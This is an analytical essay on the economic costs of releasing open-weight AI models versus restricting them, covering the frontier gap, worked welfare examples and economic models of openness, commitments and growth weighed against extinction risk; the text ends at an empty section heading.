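# The economic costs of committing to open-source AI, and the trade-off with controlling AI development

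## What open release and control mean, and who bears the cost

Open-source artificial intelligence, as most people loosely use the term, means AI models that developers publish for anyone to download, run and alter. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have published leading models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on their own computers and charge for access. A developer that publishes a model gives up much of what it could have charged, as well as the power to change or withdraw the model later. If it doesn't publish, it keeps that power but may lose customers to a rival that does, and some people who would have used a cheap model go without one. Governments face the same choice when they decide whether to let companies publish. Different people bear the costs in each case, so the best choice for a developer may not be the best for its country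 or the world.

### Weights, releases and promises

Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Whoever has the weights and large enough computers can run the model without asking its developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. With a closed model the weights stay with the developer, and customers usually reach it through an API, a connection that carries their requests to someone else's computers and brings back the answers. (Companies sell API access to open-weight models too, for customers who don't want to run the machines themselves.)

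"Open source" has a stricter meaning. The standard, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, requires developers to make the weights, all the necessary code and information about the training data freely available on approved legal terms. Hardly any prominent model meets this standard. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data recipe. "Open-source AI" in policy debates therefore nearly always means open-weight AI. The missing data seriously hinder scientists who want to rebuild a model from scratch, but they make little difference to control, because the weights are enough to run a model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

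Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. A closed developer can monitor requests for misuse, filter them, ban a customer, fix a weakness or retire the model, because every request passes through machines it controls. After publication, copies run on private machines that the developer can't see. The model may still refuse harmful requests because it was trained to, but a user with the weights can often train that habit away. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the developer's loss of control as permanent. AISI also lists permanence as a benefit, because a business that builds on open weights has a base that no supplier can alter or discontinue. Hardware still limits who can run the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example,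 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than an ordinary personal computer can hold in memory.

An open-release commitment is a promise or rule that a developer will publish future models, either immediately or after a set delay. A developer deciding whether to release a finished model can test it first and knows roughly what it is giving away, but a commitment may cover models that nobody has trained yet.

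Small promises of this kind are already common. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on sale on 16 July 2026 with the weights due by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Moonshot did the same in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, promising the weights by 4 November and releasing them that day. Until then, as Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, "open-weight" described only an intention. Moonshot had meanwhile measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), so a developer that has promised a release still has some control over what it releases.

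Those promises ran for eleven days and concerned finished models. A standing commitment lasts much longer and covers models that don't exist yet, but it is easier to undo than a release. A company can break its word, though it may damage its reputation or, if a contract binds it, face legal liability. The economic effect of a commitment depends on whether investors, customers and rivals believe it, because they act on it before the company releases any weights.

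### Ways of restricting a model

A restriction is any measure by a company or a state that limits who may build, obtain or use a model. The simplest is for a company to withhold the weights while selling access to the model, or to withhold the model entirely. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, listed Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" as unreleased in May 2026.

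Staged access lets some users in before others. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, first to trusted defenders of important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The paper, written by Anthropic researchers five months after Mythos Preview was announced, discusses GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai with strong abilities of the same kind. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its alarm deserves some skepticism, but the dates are a matter of record and show that the defenders had a head start of a few months.

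*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes staged release as a general rule, under which a developer opens a model further only as evidence of its safety accumulates.

"Licensing" covers two different restrictions. A developer can publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. Such terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. A state can also require a company to obtain a licence before it trains or offers a model, when the state can still prevent it from doing so. Export controls are a special case, requiring a government licence before a technology goes to foreigners. The United States has applied them since 2022 to advanced AI chips bound for China, and chips, unlike weights, cannot be copied over the internet. Finally, governments or companies can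 limit the pace of development, for instance by capping the computation used in training or by requiring a pause for tests between generations.

The US government has so far left open weights largely alone. According to Mozilla, it debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against one. The White House reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk under a voluntary framework, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August that the framework did not cover open models. If so, the review excludes open models even though their developers, unlike those of closed models, cannot withdraw them after release.

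### The frontier gap

The frontier gap is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. It roughly measures how long closed developers, acting alone, can delay open access to a capability by withholding their weights, since an open-weight model of similar ability tends to follow after about that interval.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It matched each open model with the earlier closed model that had done about as well. On 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software and breaking codes, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 equalled closed models released four months before it. On longer exercises, which require a model to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven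 months older. AISI has fewer of these exercises and gives them less weight. AISI's December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the gap had broadly held.

Other groups measure the gap between open and closed models differently. Epoch AI and CAISI (2026), in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, both combine many tests into a single index of ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applies Epoch's method to cyber skills alone. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a public index and counts the days between an open model and the first closed model on sale that had reached its score.

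| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
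| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (best US model) | 177 days |

Some of the spread depends on when the gap was measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, simply because 29 days had passed. The shorter figures may also understate how far open models lag. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, holds that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores, in ways that tests capture badly. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The amount of progress made in a month also varies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put Kimi K3 at least four and probably six months behind, fewer than before, but added that "the months are denser now". Three to eight months is a fair reading of the whole range.

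### Who loses and who gains: an illustration

The costs to a developer, its country and the world are easiest to separate with an example. The numbers below are invented and are not estimates for any real model.

Suppose that at a price P users want Q = 10 − P units of a model's work, and that each unit costs 1 in computing. A closed developer with no rivals makes a profit of (P − 1)(10 − P), which is highest at a price of 5.5, halfway between 1 and 10. It sells 4.5 units at a margin of 4.5 each, for a profit of 20.25. Users also gain, because most of them would have paid more than 5.5. The value they get beyond what they pay, called consumer surplus, is the area of the triangle between the demand line and the price, ½ × 4.5 × 4.5 = 10.125.

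If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model for the cost of the computing, so competition among hosting companies drives the price down to that cost, which is 1.

| | Closed | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 5.5 | 1 |
| Units used | 4.5 | 9 |
| Developer's profit | 20.25 | 0 |
| Consumer surplus | 10.125 | 40.5 |
| Total | 30.375 | 40.5 |

The developer loses 20.25 and users gain 30.375. Two thirds of the users' gain is money that used to go to the developer, because the 4.5 units they already bought now cost 4.5 less each. The remaining 10.125 is new value and is also the net gain to the world. It comes from people who valued the work at more than 1 but less than 5.5 and previously went without it.

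Whether the developer's country gains depends on where the users live. If all the developer's owners live in that country and users there receive a share h of the users' total gain, the country's net gain is 30.375h − 20.25, which is positive only if h exceeds two thirds. If h is one half, the country loses about 5.1 while foreigners gain about 15.2. The two-thirds threshold holds for any straight demand line with a constant running cost, not just for the numbers 10 and 1, but a curved line would give a different fraction.

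The illustration leaves out several things that could reverse the result. A developer may recover part of its loss by selling complements (products that sell better when the model is cheap) or through knowledge spillovers (learning from improvements that outsiders make). If an equally good open model is already available, the price is already near 1 and publishing costs the developer little, so the frontier gap affects revenue as well as safety. Release may also do harm, and an expected harm to the world above 10.125 would outweigh the whole net gain, even though users would still be far better off as buyers.

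The largest omission is the cost of training. Suppose it is 15. A closed developer earns 20.25, recovers the 15 and keeps 5.25. After training, publishing still adds 10.125 to the world's total. But a developer that knows in advance that it must publish for nothing expects to lose the full 15, so it does not train the model. The world then gets neither the 40.5 of an open model nor the 30.375 of a closed one. A single unexpected release does not prevent training in this way, but a commitment that the developer believes does, unless the developer has other income.

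A delay before publication can help. If the developer earns profit evenly over the model's selling life, it needs to keep the model closed for about 74 percent of that life to recover 15. With a selling life of one year, eleven days would bring in about 0.6.

Selling a closed model doesn't always solve the problem either. If training costs 30, no seller charging a single price can recover it, even though an open model would be worth 40.5 to its users, so someone else would have to pay. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the US government pay through an advance market commitment, a promise to give developers a set sum for open-weight models that meet stated standards. He thinks this would take tens of billions of dollars, and cites reports that some open-weight laboratories struggle to raise capital because investors are less keen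 on companies whose main product is free. Lambert, writing in mid-2026, expected Chinese open-weight laboratories to be the first to have trouble getting funding, perhaps before the end of the year.

Public funding moves the training cost from the developer to taxpayers, but it does not much change the country's overall gain or loss. The country bears the training cost of 15 whether the model is open or closed, so an open model still leaves it better off than a closed one only if more than two thirds of the users' gain goes to domestic users. If the alternative is no model at all, a domestic share of 37 percent is enough.

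## Economic models of when a company gains by releasing its models

In the illustration above, publishing the weights cost the developer its entire profit of 20.25. Companies still publish strong models, and economists have tried to work out what they gain. Most explanations combine the idea that a free model can help a company sell something else with the idea that outsiders may improve the model in ways the company can use. Whether these benefits make up for the lost sales depends heavily on how far ahead the model is.

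### One developer's choice and a rule for everyone

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an early analysis. He used "openness" mainly to mean promptly publishing code, algorithms and scientific results, though most of his reasoning also applies to weights. Publishing existing work lets more people use it at almost no cost, because one person's use of an idea or program doesn't leave less for others. Bostrom expected a small short-run gain from this, since so much AI research was already public.

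Over a longer period, having to share results can weaken a developer's incentive to do research. A firm often pays for research because it hopes to be the only seller of the result for a while, and it can charge less if it must share the result at once. Bostrom takes this trade-off from the economist Joseph Schumpeter. A monopoly makes existing products too expensive, but the prospect of one encourages firms to develop new products.

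Bostrom doesn't think that openness would end private research. Copying takes time, so a firm that publishes still has a short head start, and good researchers like to work where they can publish. A firm may also own a complement, meaning an asset that the invention makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore. It profits from its own deposits even if every other mining company copies the method, though less than if the others had to pay for it. Openness also saves money that firms would have spent duplicating research and negotiating over patents.

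Bostrom then distinguishes a general rule from one developer's decision. A rule, such as a legal duty to publish, lowers the profit every developer can expect from future work, and he cannot say whether the freer flow of ideas would make up for it. He thinks slightly slower progress might be worth accepting because people would get existing technology more cheaply, but that a large slowdown would eventually outweigh this gain. He is more hopeful about a single laboratory that chooses to be more open than is profitable, though he cites a growth model by Saint-Paul in which free innovations can drive out so much commercial innovation that growth falls.

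He is more hopeful about the single laboratory because he explicitly assumes that the money it gives up would otherwise have been spent on consumption, with no effect on technology. That might be true of a philanthropist, but not of a company that pays for its next model out of sales of the last one. Such a company's commitment can therefore discourage investment much as a general rule would, even though it binds nobody else.

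Bostrom's main worry about openness was its effect on races between AI developers. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead. It can spend up to six months on safety work and still finish first. If publication lets its rivals catch up within a month, it would lose the lead by taking any precaution that requires more than a month, so it may skip the precaution. Bostrom did not conclude that secrecy was better, because he also thought openness made it less likely that a small group would keep the benefits of AI for itself. The race argument assumes that the leader is ahead because of what it knows. If it is ahead mainly because it has more computing power, publication does less to help rivals catch up.

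### Complements and outside improvements

A common explanation for why companies give software away is that it increases demand for complements they sell, such as cloud computing or advertising. This explains a low price better than it explains published weights, because a company could charge less and still keep the weights private.

In the earlier illustration, suppose the developer also earns m from a complement for each unit of the model used. If it keeps the weights, its best price is (11 − m)/2 and it earns (9 + m)²/4, including income from the complement. If it publishes them, users take 9 units and it earns 9m. The difference is (9 − m)²/4, which is never negative, so publishing never pays better than keeping the weights. Publishing costs the developer 20.25 when m = 0 but only 6.25 when m = 4, because a developer that kept the weights would already have cut its price from 5.5 to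 3.5 to sell more of the complement.

Outside improvements can make publishing profitable, but only if the developer also has a complement. Suppose other people improve the model once the weights are out, raising the most anyone would pay for a unit from 10 to 10 + g. The developer then earns m(9 + g) by publishing. With m = 4, publishing earns more than keeping the weights private once g exceeds about 1.6. With m = 0, the developer earns nothing by publishing, however large g is, because the whole gain goes to users and other firms.

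Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, builds a fuller theory on the same combination. A firm first looks at the best existing open model and decides whether to develop a better one. If it does, it can publish the new model permanently or keep it closed for another period. Keeping it closed brings in immediate licence income from other companies that pay for API access. Publishing it brings outside contributions, which improve the model faster and so raise profits in the firm's own applications. The firm also decides how much computing to use to fit the model into those applications.

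The main prediction is that a firm's willingness to publish rises and then falls with its size, which Habibi measures as the firm's share of all the applications that could use such a model. A firm with few applications has little use for a better model and prefers the licence income. A firm that owns nearly all of them gains little from publishing because outsiders can add little to its own work.

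A simplified version, not Habibi's own, shows where the shape comes from. Let s be the firm's share of applications and L what the whole market would pay for licences. Let G be the value of outside improvement if everyone in the market were an outsider. The firm captures a fraction s of any improvement, but outsiders own only 1 − s of the applications and contribute in proportion. They are also the only buyers of licences. The gain from publishing is then:

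s(1 − s)G − (1 − s)L = (1 − s)(sG − L)

With G = 100 and L = 30, a firm loses by publishing if its share is below 30 percent. The gain peaks at about 12 when the share is 65 percent and falls to zero at 100 percent. If publishing also has a fixed cost of 5 for testing and legal work, only firms with shares between about 38 and 92 percent publish. A bigger quality lead over the free alternatives raises L, because customers will pay more to avoid them, and once L is above G, no firm publishes.

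Habibi's theory has the same implication about leads, and two others. When good open models already exist, only larger firms gain from developing a better one, since a small firm that depends on licences has little to charge for. And a firm with a wide lead may want to make the open-source community less effective, because this slows the development of free competitors. Habibi connects this with large technology companies' calls to regulate open releases. Such a company may be sincerely worried about safety, but it would also have a commercial reason to call for regulation.

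Habibi used nearly 1.4 million US patent applications filed between 2019 and 2023 to find out where real firms stand on the curve. He mapped each firm's research by its patent classes and found that very different kinds of firm had research compatible with language models. Of the patent classes that appear alongside language generation, Microsoft's applications covered 12 percent, Google's 13 percent, Meta's 11 percent and IBM's 25 percent. If patents are a fair guide to the uses of a language model, even the largest technology companies cover a modest share of them, and most of the useful work on such a model would happen outside any one company. Patents are a rough guide, though, because a company can sell many AI products without patenting them.

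He then tested the prediction about leads on models in a Stanford University database. He measured each model's lead as its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25 out of 100, minus the score of the best open model at the time. Models with a 10-point larger lead were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be released. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percent less likely to release their models than others, but Big Tech companies were 20 percent more likely to release theirs than other for-profit developers.

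This correlation could partly run the other way, since a company that already intends to sell a model has more reason to spend on making it good. MMLU scores were also missing for many models, which is why Habibi concentrated on the strongest ones. The theory explains less well why Moonshot and Z.ai publish leading models without owning anything like Google's range of applications, possibly because it compares a new model only with the best open one. A company that is ahead of the open models but behind several closed ones can't charge much for access either, so it gives up less by publishing.

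Habibi also looked for these outside contributions by combining publication records with activity on GitHub, the site where many programmers share code. He found that language-model researchers did significantly more research-related work after Meta released its LLaMA model. LLaMA came out about three months after ChatGPT, when interest in the field was growing quickly anyway, so the estimated size of the effect depends on how well his comparison removes that trend. The study is still some of the best evidence that releases produce knowledge spillovers, but it doesn't measure how much of the benefit went to Meta.

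### Keeping customers when a rival arrives

Habibi considers a firm worried about free alternatives, whereas *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when openness helps a particular competitor. Its theory covers two periods and involves an incumbent developer, a later entrant with an equally capable model, and a company (the deployer) that adapts one of their models into a product for users.

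In the first period, the incumbent has no competitor. It sets a fee w per unit of use, which can be high or low, and a level of openness x, which covers documentation and tools as well as weights. The deployer earns θ per unit of use before the fee and decides how much effort Q to put into adapting the model. Use equals Q, because a better product attracts more use. Adapting the model costs cQ²/(1 + x), so openness makes it cheaper, and the deployer maximizes its profit by choosing Q = (1 + x)(θ − w)/(2c).

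In the second period the entrant arrives, and the deployer can stay or switch. If it stays, its experience with the incumbent's model lowers its costs by a factor of 1 + kQ, where k measures how much it learns from each unit of past use. If it switches, the public tools and knowledge that came from the incumbent's openness lower its costs by a factor of 1 + x. There is no third period to worry about, so both developers are now as open as possible, and both charge the low fee. The deployer therefore stays with the incumbent only if

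kQ ≥ x

In other words, its private experience must be worth at least as much as what the incumbent has given away. The incumbent wants to be open because openness increases use, and with it the deployer's experience, but openness also helps the entrant. It has three sensible strategies:

- Harvest: charge the high fee, open fully, and accept that the deployer will leave.
- Defend: charge the high fee, but restrict openness just enough to keep the deployer.
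- Dominate: charge the low fee, so that use and experience grow enough to keep the deployer despite greater openness.

As learning becomes stronger, the incumbent moves from Harvest to Defend and then to Dominate, while openness falls sharply and later recovers. The table uses the paper's formulas and illustrative values (θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5). Welfare is the sum of all profits and consumer surplus.

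| Learning, k | Strategy | First fee | First openness | Welfare, free choice | Welfare, full openness required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 154.2 | 154.2 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 56.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.24 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.17 | 133.8 | 154.2 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 158.7 | 154.2 |

A law requiring full openness always leads to Harvest here, because the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer and so charges the high fee while it can. This gives much higher welfare than Defend but slightly lower welfare than Dominate at k = 0.26. Compared with Dominate, the higher fee cuts first-period use from 5.4 to 3.1, which lowers welfare by 13.0, while easier adaptation of the entrant's model raises second-period use from 13.6 to 14.1, which adds only 8.4. Xu and colleagues call this the openness trap.

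With these values, the trap exists only for k between about 0.257 and 0.267. Above that range, the incumbent could keep the deployer even at full openness, a case the paper excludes. The paper's first version, from October 2025, emphasized the trap much more. It stated that a mandate reduces welfare whenever learning is strong enough, and suggested that developers might instead register information privately with a regulator. The November 2026 revision keeps the trap but shows that it doesn't exist for some values.

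The revision also lets some of the deployer's experience carry over to the entrant's model. In its worked example, with k = 0.25 and a carryover coefficient of 0.05, the incumbent chooses Defend and a mandate raises welfare from 60.5 to 193.5. For the values in the table, the trap disappears once that coefficient exceeds about 0.005, or 2 percent of k. Engineers who have learned to test and correct one language model surely carry more than that over to the next, so the trap looks like a weak argument against openness rules. The trap also disappears if the entrant's users can reuse less than two thirds as much of the incumbent's published work as the basic version assumes.

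Entry costs can strengthen the case for a mandate. If entering the market costs between about 2.8 and 7.0, the incumbent can limit its openness enough to keep rivals out, and then charge the high fee in the second period as well. With the values above, a mandate raises welfare throughout that range, even after subtracting the cost of entry.

These results depend on two large omissions. Xu and colleagues take the AI models as given and equally good, so no company has to recover the cost of training, and a mandate can't stop anyone from building a model. They also leave out other hosting companies. Under Harvest, the incumbent is fully open and still charges a high fee. A company can do this if it publishes documentation and tools for a service that only it runs, but if it publishes weights, rival hosts can undercut it, as in the earlier illustration. The paper's first version used Meta's Llama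 as its example of Dominate, although anyone who downloads Llama can run it without paying Meta for access. The revision relies more on Alibaba, which publishes Qwen models and sells access to them on its own cloud. The theory is therefore more informative about disclosure rules than about compulsory release of weights.

A subsidy can also lead an incumbent to offer a less open model. If the state pays part of the deployer's fee for each unit of use, high-fee strategies become more profitable, and an incumbent that would have chosen Dominate may choose the less open Defend. The deployer then pays more than before, even after the subsidy. Hedlin's proposed advance market commitment would not create this incentive, because it would pay for published models, not for use.

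### A legal threshold for "open"

Laws usually define what counts as open and regulate other models more strictly; they rarely require full openness. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties, unless the developer charges for the models. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer et al., 2025) studies how the threshold for counting as open changes what developers release.

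In their theory, a developer has a model of performance a and a specialist company can improve it to A. They first bargain over δ, the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model. The developer then picks a level of openness x between 0 and 1, and the specialist decides how much to improve the model, which is cheaper when x is higher. The developer's payoff is:

[εx + δ(1 − x)]A − ax − cA(1 − x) − p (if x is below the threshold)

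The first term is income, which shifts from the developer's share of sales to the value of a better reputation, ε, as openness rises. The second is the cost of documenting a model and managing its risks before release, which grows with the model's performance. The third is the cost of running the model for customers. The burden of the rules that open models are exempt from is p.

Without a rule on openness, weaker models tend to be more open, because they need a specialist's improvements before they can earn much, while strong models sell well as they are. A minimum openness threshold doesn't affect a developer that already meets it. A developer that falls short can pay the penalty p, raise its openness exactly to the threshold, or not release the model.

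An example with invented values shows all three responses. Let a = 0.2, δ = 0.5, ε = 0.3 and c = 0.1. The developer can offer an API (x = 0.1), release open weights (x = 0.5) or publish everything, including the training data (x = 1). The payoffs are in thousandths and account for the specialist's best response.

| Rule | API | Open weights | Everything | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
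| None | 69 | 31 | −5 | API |
| Weights count as open, p = 50 | 19 | 31 | −5 | Open weights |
| Only everything counts, p = 50 | 19 | −19 | −5 | API, and bears the burden |
| Only everything counts, p = 80 | −11 | −49 | −5 | No release |

A stricter definition can thus reduce openness. If qualifying also required releasing training data, a developer that would have published its weights to qualify might decide that qualifying isn't worth it. The response also depends on how good the model is. With a = 0.5, the API is worth 156 and open weights are worth −14, so no burden is heavy enough to make the developer publish the weights. It bears a burden of up to 156 and withholds the model if the burden is heavier. Qiu and colleagues likewise find that a model's initial performance determines whether a heavier penalty or a higher threshold has more effect.

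The pattern for strong models comes partly from the assumption that release costs grow with performance. That assumption seems reasonable if stronger models need more safety testing before release, but a developer that skips the testing avoids much of the cost. My example also holds the revenue share fixed, whereas in the full theory the two companies bargain over it.

### What a binding promise adds

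In these theories, outsiders see how open a model is before they invest in it. A promise would add nothing, because they can already see what was released and nobody can take it back. Promises matter when outsiders have to invest before a release. For example, a company might spend two years building a product around one family of models, and lose much of that investment if the next generation is closed or the price of access doubles. If the company believes that future versions will be open, it can invest more safely, and the developer may gain from the improvements and the extra demand for the developer's complements.

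A developer that promises to publish a future model gives up the option to keep it closed. Suppose the model is equally likely to have a small lead or a large one. Keeping it closed would earn 2 with a small lead and 20 with a large one, while publishing would earn 5 either way, through complements and outside improvements. A developer free to choose would publish with a small lead, keep the model closed with a large one, and earn 12.5 on average. A developer bound to publish would earn 5, so it gains from the promise only if the additional early investment by outsiders is worth more than 7.5 to it.

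Once outsiders have invested, the developer has a strong reason to break its promise if its lead turns out to be large. Closing the model then earns 15 more than publishing it, and the developer may keep much of the benefit from what outsiders have already built. The promise is credible only if breaking it would cost at least 15 in damages, lost customers or lost staff. If outsiders can see that the cost is lower, they expect the developer to publish only when the lead is small, just as they would without a promise. Habibi's finding that developers were least likely to publish the models that were furthest ahead suggests that this temptation is real.

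Xu and colleagues describe a similar problem with prices. In the version of their model with entry costs, the incumbent can keep a rival out by announcing a low fee for the second period, but once the rival has stayed out, the incumbent would rather charge a high fee. The announcement therefore works only if a contract or a published price list binds the incumbent for the whole period. Publishing weights can also bind a developer, because it can't later raise the price of a model that anyone may host. This gives a company with complements a reason to publish when charging less would not be enough. However, publishing protects customers only for the models already released, not for the next generation.

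Allowing a delay before release makes the promise easier to keep. If the developer in the example may wait until half of a model's earning life has passed, it earns 12.5 (half of 20 plus half of 5) from a large lead while keeping its promise. Breaking the promise then gains it 7.5 instead of 15, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter it. But outsiders get the model later and will probably invest less.

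Customers or a government could sometimes compensate a company, at little cost, for committing to openness. In the Xu calculation with k = 0.20, a binding duty of full openness would reduce the incumbent's profit only from 7.92 to 7.81 and raise total welfare from 56.4 to 154.2. With k = 0.26, it would reduce the incumbent's profit by 18 percent and also reduce welfare. A company would also find a promise it makes alone less attractive than a rule for all. Both would require it to share its work when it is ahead, but only the rule would entitle it to use its rivals' work when it is behind.

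The same promise limits what a developer can do about safety. When a developer has a large lead, it profits most from keeping its model closed, and it also has the most time to test the model before others catch up. An exception for dangerous models would let it use that time. But the exception would apply most often to the strongest models, which the developer already has a commercial reason to keep closed, and outsiders who can't examine a model would find it hard to tell whether the developer withheld it for safety or for profit.

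## Economic models of the growth lost by restricting AI

A developer that keeps a model closed because it may be dangerous gives up some of the benefits of wider use, and a government that slows every developer gives up more. Economists have mostly weighed this loss against the risk of catastrophe, including human extinction. They usually ask how quickly or widely society should use AI in general, and say little about publishing model weights. Their theories are still relevant to open release, because it can affect growth, risk and the ability to stop.

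### Growth against the risk of extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, supposes that advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g but has a chance δ of killing everyone in each year of use. Society chooses how many years, T, to use it. Consumption then rises by a factor of e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Society does best by continuing until

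v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6. Suppose AI brings growth of 10 percent a year and a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent. The first year of use then raises consumption by 10 percent, for an expected loss worth 6 percent, and is worth the risk. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive, so v rises. Society should stop when v reaches 10.

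How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare and v rises slowly, so society should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, welfare has an upper limit however much consumption grows, and society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the total risk has reached 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is only 5 and society shouldn't start in either case. Jones made up the risk figures, so the results illustrate how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions and shouldn't be read as recommending a particular number of years.

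The formula can also roughly assess a restriction that slows growth without stopping it. When v is 6, giving up one percentage point of growth is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly extinction risk by more than a sixth of a percentage point. For someone with half the average American's consumption, v is only 2.5 (with γ = 2), so the risk would have to fall by more than 0.4 points. Poorer people gain more from growth, so they would accept more risk for it, and a restriction that seems worthwhile in a rich country can seem unjustified in a poor one.

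Jones also considers a one-time risk that society takes when it first adopts AI. With γ = 2 and growth of 10 percent, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption would raise this only to 7.1 percent, because welfare has an upper limit. But if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to 29 percent. Longer lives offset the risk of death directly, and their value doesn't diminish the way the value of extra consumption does.

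Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious answer. ("P(doom)" is an informal term for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster.) In their model, society either builds an AI that takes over the main economic decisions and raises growth to 30 percent a year, or never builds it and grows at 1.75 percent. If society discounts the future at 3 percent a year and γ is 1.5, it should build the AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is no more than 0.28 percent.

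Growiec and Prettner's result depends as much on how they value life as on risk aversion, which they emphasize. Their published thresholds imply a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the subsistence level, at which life is no better than death in their theory. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with the 6 that Jones uses. The last column below shows the thresholds recalculated with a value of 6 and everything else unchanged.

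| Risk aversion, γ | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk, as published | Highest acceptable risk if the value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

The 0.28 percent threshold therefore looks much too low. Their other main conclusion, that the world should spend far more on AI safety, holds up better. With γ = 1, they find that society should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life reduces this only to about 80 percent.

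In both models, waiting does not make AI safer, but Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. Houlden (2024), in a post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, added pauses to Jones's model. His code, which he corrected in 2025, shows that a pause is best in some cases.

### Delay as lost lives

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures the cost of delay mainly in deaths. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people, which Bostrom expects could cure diseases and reverse aging. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x that it kills everyone, would then give them longer lives on average than never launching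 it if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

This comparison leaves out the option of launching later, which Bostrom considers next. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but some people die before they can benefit. He assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year before the launch. Waiting another year is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a successful launch by more than roughly 2.5 percent of its current value. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 20 percent.

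The 2.5 percent figure overstates how many people would die during a short delay, because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today won't die for decades. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. At that rate, society in the same example should wait until the risk had fallen to about 7 percent. Counting people who might live in the future would generally justify longer waits as well, but Bostrom leaves that for later work.

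Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest just after they have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years before using the system widely. The developer must keep the system to itself during the pause, so a commitment to publish the weights immediately would rule the pause out, and a commitment to publish them after a fixed delay of a few weeks would usually make it too short.

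### Slow adoption while harms are uncertain

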